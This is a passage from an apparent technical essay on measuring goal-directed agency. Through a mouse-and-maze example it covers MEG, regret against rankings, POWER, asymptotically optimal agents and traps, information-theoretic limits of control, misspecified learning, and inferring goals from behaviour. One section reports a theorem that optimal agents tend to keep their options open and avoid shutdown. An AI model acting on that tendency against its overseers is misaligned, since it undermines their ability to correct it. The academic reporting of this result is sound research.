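The mouse from earlier sections smells which side the cheese is on and then moves left or right. With both doors open, it always eats if it follows the smell. If someone shuts the left door, the mouse can push at it but can't open it. It then eats only when the cheese is on the right, which is half the time, and no policy could do better. A mouse that moved at random would eat a quarter of the time, so the capability-relative score of the mouse that follows the smell is (0.5 − 0.25) / (0.5 − 0.25) = 1.

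The mouse's MEG falls from 0.69 to 0.35. When the cheese is on the right, the goal of eating predicts the mouse's move perfectly, which is 0.69 nats better than a uniform guess. When the cheese is on the left, the mouse can't get it whatever it does, so the goal predicts its move no better than a uniform guess. The average gain is (0.69 + 0) / 2 = 0.35.

We could instead delete "left" from the mouse's list of actions, leaving only one. The mouse still eats half the time, but so would a mouse choosing at random, so the capability-relative score is zero divided by zero. MEG, MacDermott and colleagues' score, is zero, as it is for any decision with only one possible action.

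To compare the mouse with the best imaginable action, one could use the maze with both doors open as the standard. In that maze, random movement succeeds half the time and the best policy always succeeds, so a mouse that eats half the time scores (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.

| Description of the shut door | Mouse's success | Random success | Best success | Capability-relative score | MEG (nats) |
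|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse can push at it | 50% | 25% | 50% | 1 | 0.35 |
| "Left" is not an action | 50% | 50% | 50% | undefined | 0 |
| The open maze is the standard | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |

The last MEG score assumes that the mouse keeps pushing at the door whenever it smells cheese behind it. A mouse that had learned to go right every day would eat just as often, but its MEG measured against the open maze would be zero, because it would seem to ignore the smell. The open maze is therefore a poor standard for a mouse that has adapted to the shut one.

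The first description seems right for a real mouse, which can still send a signal to its legs. The second would suit a program whose list of commands doesn't include "left". Garrabrant and colleagues count actions another way, treating two acts as one if they have the same outcome in every state of the environment. In the open maze, following the smell, fleeing it, always going left and always going right are four different acts. With the left door shut, following the smell has the same results as always going right, and fleeing it the same results as always going left, so two acts remain if we record only whether the mouse eats.

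In a sealed box, all four acts count as one, so a mouse that can run around has no more choice than one that can't move. If we also recorded the mouse's position, it would have several acts again, but none would affect whether it ate.

### Choosing from what is left

The door stayed shut in these examples, but an action can also be available only on some days. *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits* (Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma, 2010) gives the examples of network routes that crash, goods that go out of stock and slot machines that other gamblers are using. Learning theorists usually measure regret against the best single action, but here that action may sometimes be unavailable.

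Kleinberg and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it already knows the average payoff of every action. It should rank the actions and always take the highest-ranked one available. They therefore compare a learner with the best ranking:

regret = expected total reward from the best ranking − learner's expected total reward

Suppose three slot machines pay 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on average, and the first is busy half the time. Following the best ranking means playing the first machine when it is free and the second otherwise, which earns 0.75 a round on average. A gambler who earns this has no regret, although he would have earned 0.15 more a round if the first machine had always been free. A gambler who always plays the second machine earns 0.6, so his regret is 0.15 a round. If we compared him only with the best machine that was always free, he would have no regret, even though he never played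 the first machine when it was free.

These gamblers also have different capability-relative scores. A gambler who picks a free machine at random averages 0.6 when all three are free and 0.45 when the first is busy, or 0.525 overall. The gambler who follows the best ranking scores 1, and the one who always uses the second machine scores (0.6 − 0.525) / (0.75 − 0.525), or one third.

A gambler who doesn't know the payoffs can learn the ranking. If he sees what every free machine pays on each round, he can choose the free machine with the highest average so far. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when the average payoffs don't change, this rule's total regret is at most 32 divided by the gap between neighbours in the ranking, summed over every neighbouring pair. Both gaps here are 0.3, so total regret is at most about 213, however many rounds he plays. This holds even if an opponent decides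 which machines are free. If he sees only the payoff of the machine he uses, his total regret must keep growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The problem is harder when an opponent also chooses the payoffs. Kleinberg and colleagues' methods for that case still have low regret, but they need too much computation to be practical with many actions. A slow computer might therefore do worse than the best ranking even while running the best program it can. *Sleeping Experts and Bandits with Stochastic Action Availability and Adversarial Rewards* presents the first efficient methods for an easier version, in which chance decides which actions are available and the opponent chooses only the payoffs.

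If we measure a gambler's regret against the best ranking of the machines, we don't count what he lost because someone else was using a machine, but we also don't count what he lost because he broke one himself. Suppose he breaks the first of two machines on the first round. On every later round, the best ranking is also limited to the second machine, so he has no further regret if he uses it. We need to measure separately what he lost by breaking the first machine.

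### How much a state leaves open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how useful a state is for a range of goals. They call the measure POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

A goal here gives each state a reward. R(s) is the reward for the current state s, and V*(s) is the most total reward an agent could expect starting from s, including R(s). A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor at the front turns the total into an average reward per step.

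Suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets the same state's reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the dead end's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, it can choose the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so the POWER of its current state is 2/3. If it can visit the other state but must come straight back each time, the POWER of its current state is only about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

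Shutting the door to the other state therefore reduces the reward the agent can get by an average of 1/6. The loss is much smaller when there are many alternatives. An agent that could settle in any of ten rooms would have a POWER of 10/11, and losing one room would reduce this by less than 0.01.

These are averages over many goals, and a particular agent may lose much more or nothing at all. A mouse whose cheese is always in the room that stays open loses nothing when the other room is shut. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on which goals we include and how much weight each gets. If every goal rewarded only the dead end, the dead end would have the most POWER.

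"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in many environments where an agent can be destroyed or shut down, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open. An agent that walks into a dead end may therefore be choosing badly, though the dead end may contain what it wants. The proof applies to agents that already follow the best policy for their environment. An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead might be unable to use the options that contribute to POWER, the paper's measure of an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals.

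### Two unmarked doors

A trap is a state from which no later action can recover what the agent lost by entering it. Suppose a mouse has to choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to a room that provides a reward of 0.9 every day forever, and the other leads to a room that never provides any reward. The mouse can't leave either room.

If the mouse goes left with probability p, it averages 0.9p a day when the good room is on the left and 0.9(1 − p) when it is on the right. These averages add up to 0.9, so at least one is 0.45 or less, even though each arrangement has a policy that earns 0.9. Always going left averages 0.9 in one arrangement and nothing in the other, while tossing a coin averages 0.45 in both. No policy does well in both arrangements, and the mouse can't learn from its mistake because it gets only one choice.

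The mouse might also be able to stay outside, where it finds 0.5 a day. If the two arrangements are equally likely, this is better than going through either door, which averages 0.45. The mouse should go left if it thinks there is more than a 5/9 chance that the good room is on the left. Staying outside still earns 0.4 a day less than the good room, whichever side that room is on.

Both doors were open to the mouse, but it had no policy that would lead it to the good room in both arrangements. If we compare it with a mouse that somehow knew which door was correct, we are using the best imaginable choice as the standard.

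### Agents that never stop exploring

Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens without this assumption. They study agents that are sure to act optimally in the long run, whichever computable environment they are in. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that with probability 1:

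V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history h grows longer

Here V(h) is the agent's expected future reward after history h, and V*(h) is the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve after the same history. A weaker version requires only that the average of V*(h) − V(h) over time shrinks to zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it reaches a point after which it never again has a real chance of being destroyed. They prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The proof assumes that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to almost perfect rewards for ever.

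The main step shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried a course of action 50 times without success and never tries it again. There is another possible environment with the same history in which a 51st attempt would bring perfect rewards forever. The agent can't tell which of the two environments it is in, and it would not be optimal in the second if it never made that attempt. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so the agent must repeat every course of action without limit for as long as it has the opportunity.

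If each attempt at an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test that possibility.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon this will happen, and an agent that explored rarely might survive for a long time. "Incapacitated" is also a strong word for an agent that can no longer destroy itself, since someone might have made its surroundings safe. Cohen and colleagues reply that, for a person or an autopilot, losing every opportunity for self-destruction would mean losing a great deal of ability.

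AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, avoids this outcome because it may stop exploring. In a simplified version of Cohen and colleagues' example, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button has a 50% chance of never giving a reward; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With γ at 0.9, trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent returns to the first button and doesn't discover the change if the second starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

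Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor explore for it. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help falls to zero. In their test environment, which contained a trap, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its exploration is only as safe as its mentor, so they recommend using a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

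### Optimality as a test for optimisers

Asymptotic optimality gives odd results for the mouse with two unmarked doors. If the mouse enters the empty room, its expected future reward and the best possible future reward are both zero, so it passes the test even if it wanders at random. As Cohen and colleagues put it, an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally". If the mouse stays outside because it thinks the two arrangements are equally likely, it falls 0.4 a day short of the best possible policy for ever and fails the test. But it made the best choice it could with what it knew, and it eats better than the mouse in the empty room.

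We could instead compare each mouse with the best it could have done from the beginning. The mouse in the empty room would then fail, as would the commuter who overslept, but so would the mouse that stayed outside. A mouse that guessed correctly would pass, even if it chose its door without thinking. No policy could pass in both arrangements, so requiring optimality from the start would exclude every possible optimiser.

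A fairer test is whether the agent chose the policy with the highest expected reward, given what it believed at the time. The mouse that stayed outside passes, and so does AIXI when it gives up on the second button. A mouse that goes through a door with no reason to favour either side fails, even if it finds the good room. But we need to know the agent's beliefs to apply this test, and an agent can pass while doing almost anything if its beliefs are as strange as those Leike and Hutter gave AIXI to keep it following a useless policy.

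## Missing information and inadequate models

An agent that lacks information can have good reasons for taking the wrong action, so our judgement of it may depend on whether we consider what was true or what it could have known. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug to a patient with an allergy that no test can detect. The patient would have been better off without the drug, but few people would blame the doctor. People might hesitate to excuse her if the patient's notes listed several bad reactions to similar drugs and her training had taught her that no such allergy exists. She would then have had evidence of the allergy, but could not have explained it by anything she believed possible.

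### No connection to the world

Suppose a planning program whose goal is to get cheese detects some on the left, and then someone cuts all its cables. Its commands now have no effect, so none is actually better than any other, and MEG is zero.

The program may still have a best command by its own beliefs. If getting the cheese has a value of 1 and the program assigns a 1% chance to its cables still working, then "go left" has an expected value of 0.01 and "go right" has an expected value of 0. Sending "go left" therefore makes sense if it has no downside. Only a program that was certain its cables were cut would have no reason to prefer one command to another.

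A program that has never received any input has only the assumptions it started with. We can ask whether its commands make sense given those assumptions, but we would have to look inside the program to find out what it assumes.

### Blindness to the relevant facts

A mouse with a blocked nose can still move, and each day it gets the cheese only if it goes to the correct side. But it can't tell which side that is, so every policy succeeds half the time. MacDermott and colleagues compare policies by their average results, so the mouse's MEG is 0, just as it is in a sealed box where no move ever matters.

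This depends on the two sides being equally likely. If the cheese were on the left on 60% of days, a mouse that couldn't smell it could do no better than always going left. It would then eat on 60% of days and have an MEG of 0.69.

Now suppose the mouse can smell again, but the smell comes from the correct side only 80% of the time. A mouse that always follows it eats on 80% of days, and no policy could do better. The clumsy mouse from earlier sections, which has a perfect nose but heads for the smell only 80% of the time, eats just as often but gets a different score.

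| Mouse | Success | Best possible success | MEG (nats) | Capability-relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smell | 50% | 50% | 0 | undefined |
| 80% reliable smell, always followed | 80% | 80% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Perfect smell, followed 80% of the time | 80% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.6 |

An observer who recorded only the cheese's location and each mouse's direction could not tell the last two mice apart. If the observer assumed that both knew where the cheese was, both would score 0.19. That assumption makes the mouse with the unreliable nose look clumsy, even though it made the best possible use of what it could smell.

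### What a bit of information can do

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on how much an agent can gain from information. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. Their result compares a controller that acts blindly with one that first observes the system:

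entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy that blind control can remove + information the controller has about the state

The information here is how much knowing the controller's reading reduces uncertainty about the system's starting state. Once the controller has its reading, it is like a blind controller facing a less uncertain system. The reading has already accounted for some of the original uncertainty, and the action can remove no more than blind control could.

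In an example from Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a controller can either leave a bit alone or flip it. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it has an entropy of 1 bit, and neither action changes that. Blind control therefore removes nothing. Now suppose the controller has a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and it flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1. The bit ends up as 0 whenever the sensor was right, so its final entropy is:

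−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

The controller has removed 0.28 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor supplies. The same is true of the mouse with the unreliable nose if the bit records whether the mouse and the cheese end up on the same side. The clumsy mouse's moves also carry 0.28 bits of information about the cheese, which equals its MEG of 0.19 nats.

A controller can also waste information. If the bit already starts as 0 four times in five, the sensor supplies 0.18 bits. But if the controller flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, the bit still ends up as 0 four times in five, so the controller has gained nothing. A mouse that watches cheese through a pane of glass has a full bit of information about which side the cheese is on, but can't use it to get the cheese.

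A controller may need a steady supply of information just to stop an unstable system from getting worse. Suppose every available action doubles the range of positions the system might occupy. Touchette and Lloyd's bound implies that the controller needs at least one bit of new information per step to keep this range from growing. With half a bit per step, the range would be about 32 times as wide after ten steps, however well the controller used what it learned. Its failure would show only that its sensor provided too little information.

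The bound also implies that a controller that removes more entropy than blind control ever could must have had at least enough information to make up the difference. But this inference can be very weak, because Touchette and Lloyd define the blind limit as the most entropy a fixed action could remove from any starting distribution. Suppose a controller can erase 10 random bits by entering a 20-bit password. A blind guess would work about one time in a million, but the blind limit is still 10 bits, because a fixed action could erase them all if the password were always the same. An observer who saw a controller erase the bits every time couldn't use the bound to show that it knew the password, though it almost certainly did.

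A controller can also lower entropy without reaching its goal. If it flipped the bit whenever the sensor read 0, the bit would usually end up as 1, and its entropy would still be 0.72 bits. Touchette and Lloyd therefore say that the ability to limit entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

### Learning when the truth is excluded

An agent can have plenty of information and still be unable to learn from it because it never considers the true environment. AIXI, which *Embedded Agency* presents as a model of optimising under uncertainty, considers every computable environment, but real agents consider far fewer.

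Suppose draughts in a maze carry the smell to the wrong side so often that it is right on only 20% of days. The mouse considers just two possibilities, that the smell is right 90% of the time or that it is right 60% of the time. It starts with even odds. After ten days, the smell has been right twice and wrong eight times, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of 60% are:

(0.6² × 0.4⁸) / (0.9² × 0.1⁸) ≈ 29,000 to 1

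The mouse has learned all it can from its experience, but following the smell is the best policy under either hypothesis. It therefore keeps following the smell and eats on only 20% of days, though it would eat on 80% if it fled the smell.

Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the probability the hypothesis gives, averaged over what really happens. The divergence is 0.33 nats a day for the 60% hypothesis and 1.36 for the 90% one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that under certain conditions, when none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate near those with the smallest divergence. The mouse becomes sure of the best hypothesis it has, even if that hypothesis fits badly.

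A learner with a correct model would converge on the truth, but one with an incorrect model may never settle on fixed beliefs. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the learner's beliefs are eventually confined to a certain set of hypotheses, but that this set may contain more than one, and the probabilities the learner assigns to them may keep changing.

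For example, suppose the smell is right exactly half the time, but the mouse considers only 30% and 70%. Both hypotheses fit equally badly. Each day multiplies the odds between them by 7/3 or 3/7, so the odds drift back and forth forever. After 100 days, the number of correct and incorrect smells will typically differ by about ten, which puts the mouse's odds at nearly 4,800 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. Although the smell is uninformative, the mouse will follow it for long periods and avoid it for others, usually with great confidence.

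### Mistakes that an agent's own actions support

An agent's actions also affect what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study agents whose policy is optimal given their beliefs, and whose beliefs, among those they consider possible, best fit the results of that policy. They call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and prove that if the agents' behaviour settles down as they learn, it settles at such an equilibrium.

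In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, then watches him perform again. The two scores are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so her comments have no effect. The instructor doesn't realise that a more ordinary performance is likely to follow an unusually good or bad one. She assumes that the second score would equal the first apart from chance and the effect of her comments.

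Suppose she begins by criticising every below-average performance and praising the rest. The students she criticises average −0.8 the first time and 0 the second, so criticism seems to raise scores by 0.8. Praise seems to lower them by the same amount. She therefore has a reason to criticise some good performances too, though dishonest comments damage her reputation. If the damage is twice the size of the score she misrepresents, Esponda and Pouzo's formula implies that she ends up criticising every score below about 0.88, which means 81% of students instead of half.

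By this point she believes that criticism adds 0.33 to a score and that praise takes away 1.43. These values fit her experience at least as well as any others she considers possible. Her policy would be sensible if comments worked as she thinks they do, but it actually lowers her reputation by about 0.26 per student and improves nobody's performance.

A wrong model doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Esponda and Pouzo also describe workers who misunderstand a tax whose rate rises with income. Suppose someone who earns x pays 0.005x² in tax and considers the effort equivalent to losing another 0.005x². The best income is 50, which leaves a net benefit of 25. A worker who thinks each extra pound is taxed at the average rate will earn 67 instead, for a net benefit of 22. Another worker wrongly thinks every extra pound is taxed at the same rate, but estimates that rate from small variations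 around their current income. The estimate is correct at the income they choose, so they earn 50.

Both workers' models exclude the truth, but only one worker is worse off as a result. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) makes a similar comparison for agents who interact with one another, to study when mistaken models might become established in a society. It judges models by the payoffs the agents actually receive, so a mistaken model can be good enough.

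### The maze, the mouse or the match

The mouse in the draughty maze fails 80% of the time, and how much of this we attribute to the environment depends on which policies we count as available to the mouse. If we count every way of responding to the smell, the best policy still fails 20% of the time, so we attribute 20 percentage points to the environment and the other 60 to the mouse. If we count only policies that would be best under one of the mouse's two hypotheses, it has to follow the smell, and we attribute all of its failures to the environment.

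The blind mouse is easier to excuse, because no change to how it thinks would let it find the cheese more than half the time while the sides are equally likely and it can't smell. The misled mouse would do much better if it could consider that the smell might usually be wrong.

The mouse also has evidence that something is wrong. Over 100 days, its preferred hypothesis predicts about 60 correct smells, but only about 20 occur, a gap of eight standard deviations. In one sense the mouse could have known better, because its observations were enough to expose the mistake, but it would have needed to ask whether all its hypotheses were wrong. The doctor with the patient's notes is in much the same position.

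This failure seems best explained by the mismatch between the mouse and the maze. The same mouse would do well in a maze where smell was usually a reliable guide, and a mouse with one more hypothesis would do well in this one. A designer who can change only the mouse may reasonably treat its narrow hypotheses as the problem, and one who can change only the maze may try to stop the draughts.

Like Alice with her painting-destroying button, the misled mouse chooses the action that is best according to its beliefs, though someone who saw only the results might think it was avoiding cheese.

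### What competent agents must know

We might expect successful agents to have good models, since bad models can make agents fail. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove a version of this for finite, fully observable environments where the agent can get from any state to any other and the effects of actions don't change over time. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

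They show how to work out the environment's dynamics from such an agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.8. If the robot can handle sequences of 101 subgoals and always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, its choices reveal this probability to within 0.06. If it achieves only 10% of the best rate, sequences of 1,001 subgoals give about the same accuracy.

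The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. For instance, we could let the robot choose between having the door open more than 75 times in 100 pushes and having it open 75 times or fewer. A competent robot will tend to pick the more likely goal, so by varying the number we can find out what its policy implies about how often the door opens.

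An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They also distinguish their result from the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that any successful controller must contain a model. They object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an entropy-minimising controller must act deterministically. A controller that always takes the same action would satisfy that.

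The new theorem shows that competence requires a world model, but an agent that fails may still have one. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent may have learned a good model but plan badly. In their tests, in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment's dynamics fairly accurately from the agents' choices, because the agents did well enough on average.

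If a blocked agent's goal is impossible, the best possible chance of success is zero, so every policy meets the standard for that goal, including doing nothing. The theorem also assumes full observation, so it doesn't cover the mouse with a blocked nose. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains information about the environment, not that the agent uses a model to plan, so it doesn't solve the agent structure problem.

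The misled mouse has a mistaken model, in which smells usually come from the right direction. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover mistaken models too, if we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model rather than in reality. We can then infer from its choices what world it believes it is in. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what we most want to find out about an agent that keeps failing.

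## Telling a blocked optimiser from something that does not optimise

A mouse comes to a fork every day for a month, goes left each time and never eats. It may want the cheese on the left but be blocked by a pane of glass. It may want cheese and wrongly believe that there is some on the left. Or it may turn left out of habit, with no interest in cheese. An observer can't tell which explanation is right by counting meals or recording every move, because the records would be the same in all three cases.

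### Why behaviour fits so many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and so accounts for the agent's biases and mistakes as well as its good sense. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

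Suppose the mouse wants to be on one side of the fork, and there are four possible planners.

| Planner | If the mouse wants the left side | If the mouse wants the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | left | right |
| Takes the worst action | right | left |
| Always goes left | left | left |
| Always goes right | right | right |

Going left fits four of the eight combinations. The mouse wants the left side in two of them and the right side in the other two, so an observer who first thought all eight equally likely learns nothing about which side it wants. A mouse that always goes left, whatever it wants, isn't optimising, but it fits the evidence just as well.

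The same problem arises for any policy and any reward function, because some planner produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve this, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. If someone moves the cheese and the mouse goes right, the mouse can't have the planner that always goes left. But it could have one that goes left in the old maze and right in the new one, regardless of what the mouse wants.

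Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such a planner, even though it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. The policy can be computed from any pair that explains it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A planner that ignores its reward function needs little more than a copy of the policy, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. The same is true of a perfectly rational agent that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds very little length. For example, an agent that likes cheese and pursues it well can be redescribed as one that hates cheese and always chooses the worst action.

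Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove it, that the explanations people would accept are more complicated than these. For example, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to reproduce such details. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a programming language designed for that purpose, but they think such a language would be unreasonable.

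### Assumptions that narrow the choice

To get any further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what agents are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone can't supply. Suppose 70% of mice take the best action and each of the other three planners accounts for 10%. If the mouse was equally likely to want either side and we see it go left, there is a 70% chance that it wants the left side and is choosing well, a 20% chance that it always goes left, and a 10% chance that it wants the right side and is choosing badly.

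These figures depend on what we assumed about mice in general. The methods in earlier sections depend on similar assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues assume that an agent is random except for how well it pursues its goal, and Orseau and colleagues choose which agents and devices to consider. Economists assume that buyers prefer more to less, and even then they can't detect inconsistency in a buyer whose budgets never cross. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share assumptions of this kind, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

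Looking inside an agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose hand only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing as if he has that pair, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he will win. If Bob does have the pair, her call fails if she wanted money and succeeds if she wanted to lose.

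The two players run different algorithms. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read the algorithm could tell which player she was, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented that chance. The structural view has the same difficulty with a program that stores a number next to the word "cheese", since the label alone does not establish what the number represents.

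### Blocking the usual route

An experimenter who assumes that an agent is fairly sensible can learn a lot by blocking its usual route. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik did this with rats in a maze that had three paths to food. Path 1 was the shortest and Path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared a final stretch, which Path 3 bypassed.

The rats first learned all three paths and came to prefer the shorter ones. If a block closed Path 1 before the junction, they went back and took Path 2. Tolman and Honzik then blocked the stretch shared by Paths 1 and 2 for the first time. A rat that ran into this block on Path 1 had to return to the start and choose again. If it was following its habits, it would try Path 2, its usual second choice, which was now closed too. Most of the rats instead went straight to Path 3, as a rat that knew how the paths were connected would.

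The position of the block makes this experiment informative. If Tolman and Honzik had only blocked Path 1 near the start, rats with just an order of preference would have switched to Path 2 as readily as rats with a map. Suppose a rat with a map takes Path 3 nine times in ten after meeting the new block, and a rat without one does so one time in ten. A single choice of Path 3 then favours the map by 9 to 1. The first choice is the most useful, because a rat can later learn from experience that Path 2 is closed. A rat might still choose Path 3 with less than a full map, for instance by avoiding any path that led back towards the block.

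Experimenters can also remove an obstacle. If someone opens a sealed box and puts cheese on the left on some days and on the right on others, a mouse that wants cheese should start to follow the smell, while one with a habit of turning left should keep turning left. Kenton and colleagues define agents by this kind of change in behaviour. As with their test, a mouse that doesn't respond may not have noticed that the box is open.

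### Letting the observer build the maze

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much an observer can learn about an agent by choosing its environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a small grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or also another square, y, on the way. The observer can find out by building walls that make x harder to reach.

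Suppose the agent discounts a reward n steps away to 0.8ⁿ of its full value, stays permanently in the square it chooses, and gets no reward elsewhere. If it chooses y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x. If it chooses x when the walls put x only 8 steps away and y is still 4, then y can be worth at most 0.8⁴, or 41%, as much as x. The agent can get what it wants in either maze, but it has to give something up, much as it would on a budget.

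Amin and Singh first consider an observer who can make any action lead anywhere. The observer finds the agent's favourite and least favourite squares with a knockout tournament, offering many choices between pairs of squares in each experiment. The observer then lets the agent either stay in a given square or take a gamble between the best and worst squares. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the value of that square. This can be done for every square at once, so about 20 experiments are enough to find the values of 100 squares to within 1% of the range between the best and the worst.

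Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5. Their main method chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and after 25 mazes its largest error averaged 0.27. Choosing mazes at random left an error of 0.97 at best.

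These results depend on the assumption that the agent always acts optimally, so we can use them to identify an optimiser's goal but not to test whether something is an optimiser. Amin and Singh accept that no number of experiments can rule out that an agent values every square equally, because any behaviour is consistent with this. If such an agent happened to act as though it wanted x, someone using their method would wrongly conclude that it did. We can dismiss this possibility only by adding an assumption, such as that indifferent agents choose at random. An indifferent agent would then match a goal named in advance on all 20 of 20 two-way choices only about one time in a million.

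### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer who can't build a new environment may have to predict what an agent would do there from its behaviour elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on such predictions. They assume that the observer can see the agent's utility, and that the agent takes the best action according to its own model of the world, which correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

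One of their examples is an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. At present, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients do well with treatment A, and half of them do well with treatment B. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good. Treatment A could therefore succeed for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment B for between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which treatment the system will prefer. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit every observation so far. In one, A succeeds for 80% of patients and B for 20%, while in the other, A succeeds for 40% and B for 80%.

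The prediction becomes easier if the new condition is already common. Suppose that 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and that patients who had it and did well made up 80% of everyone on A and 30% of everyone on B. The success rate could then be anywhere from 80% to 90% for A and from 30% to 40% for B, so the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching the agent in several environments can narrow these ranges further. But if we know only that some part of the environment will change, and not how, we can't rule out any decision, however much of the agent's earlier behaviour we have seen.

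If we have only seen a mouse in a sealed box, we can't work out what it would do outside by watching it, even if we assume that it is rational and understands the box perfectly. We have never seen it with the door open, so its model could give each possible move any chance of success in that situation, from 0% to 100%. To find out, we would have to open the box, look inside the mouse, or know how it behaved before someone put it there.

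The assumptions can be weakened a little. Bellot and colleagues show that some predictions are still possible if the agent's model is slightly wrong, or if the agent pursues something closely related to the utility the observer can see. If the agent's real goal might be unrelated to that utility, its behaviour again rules out nothing.

### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

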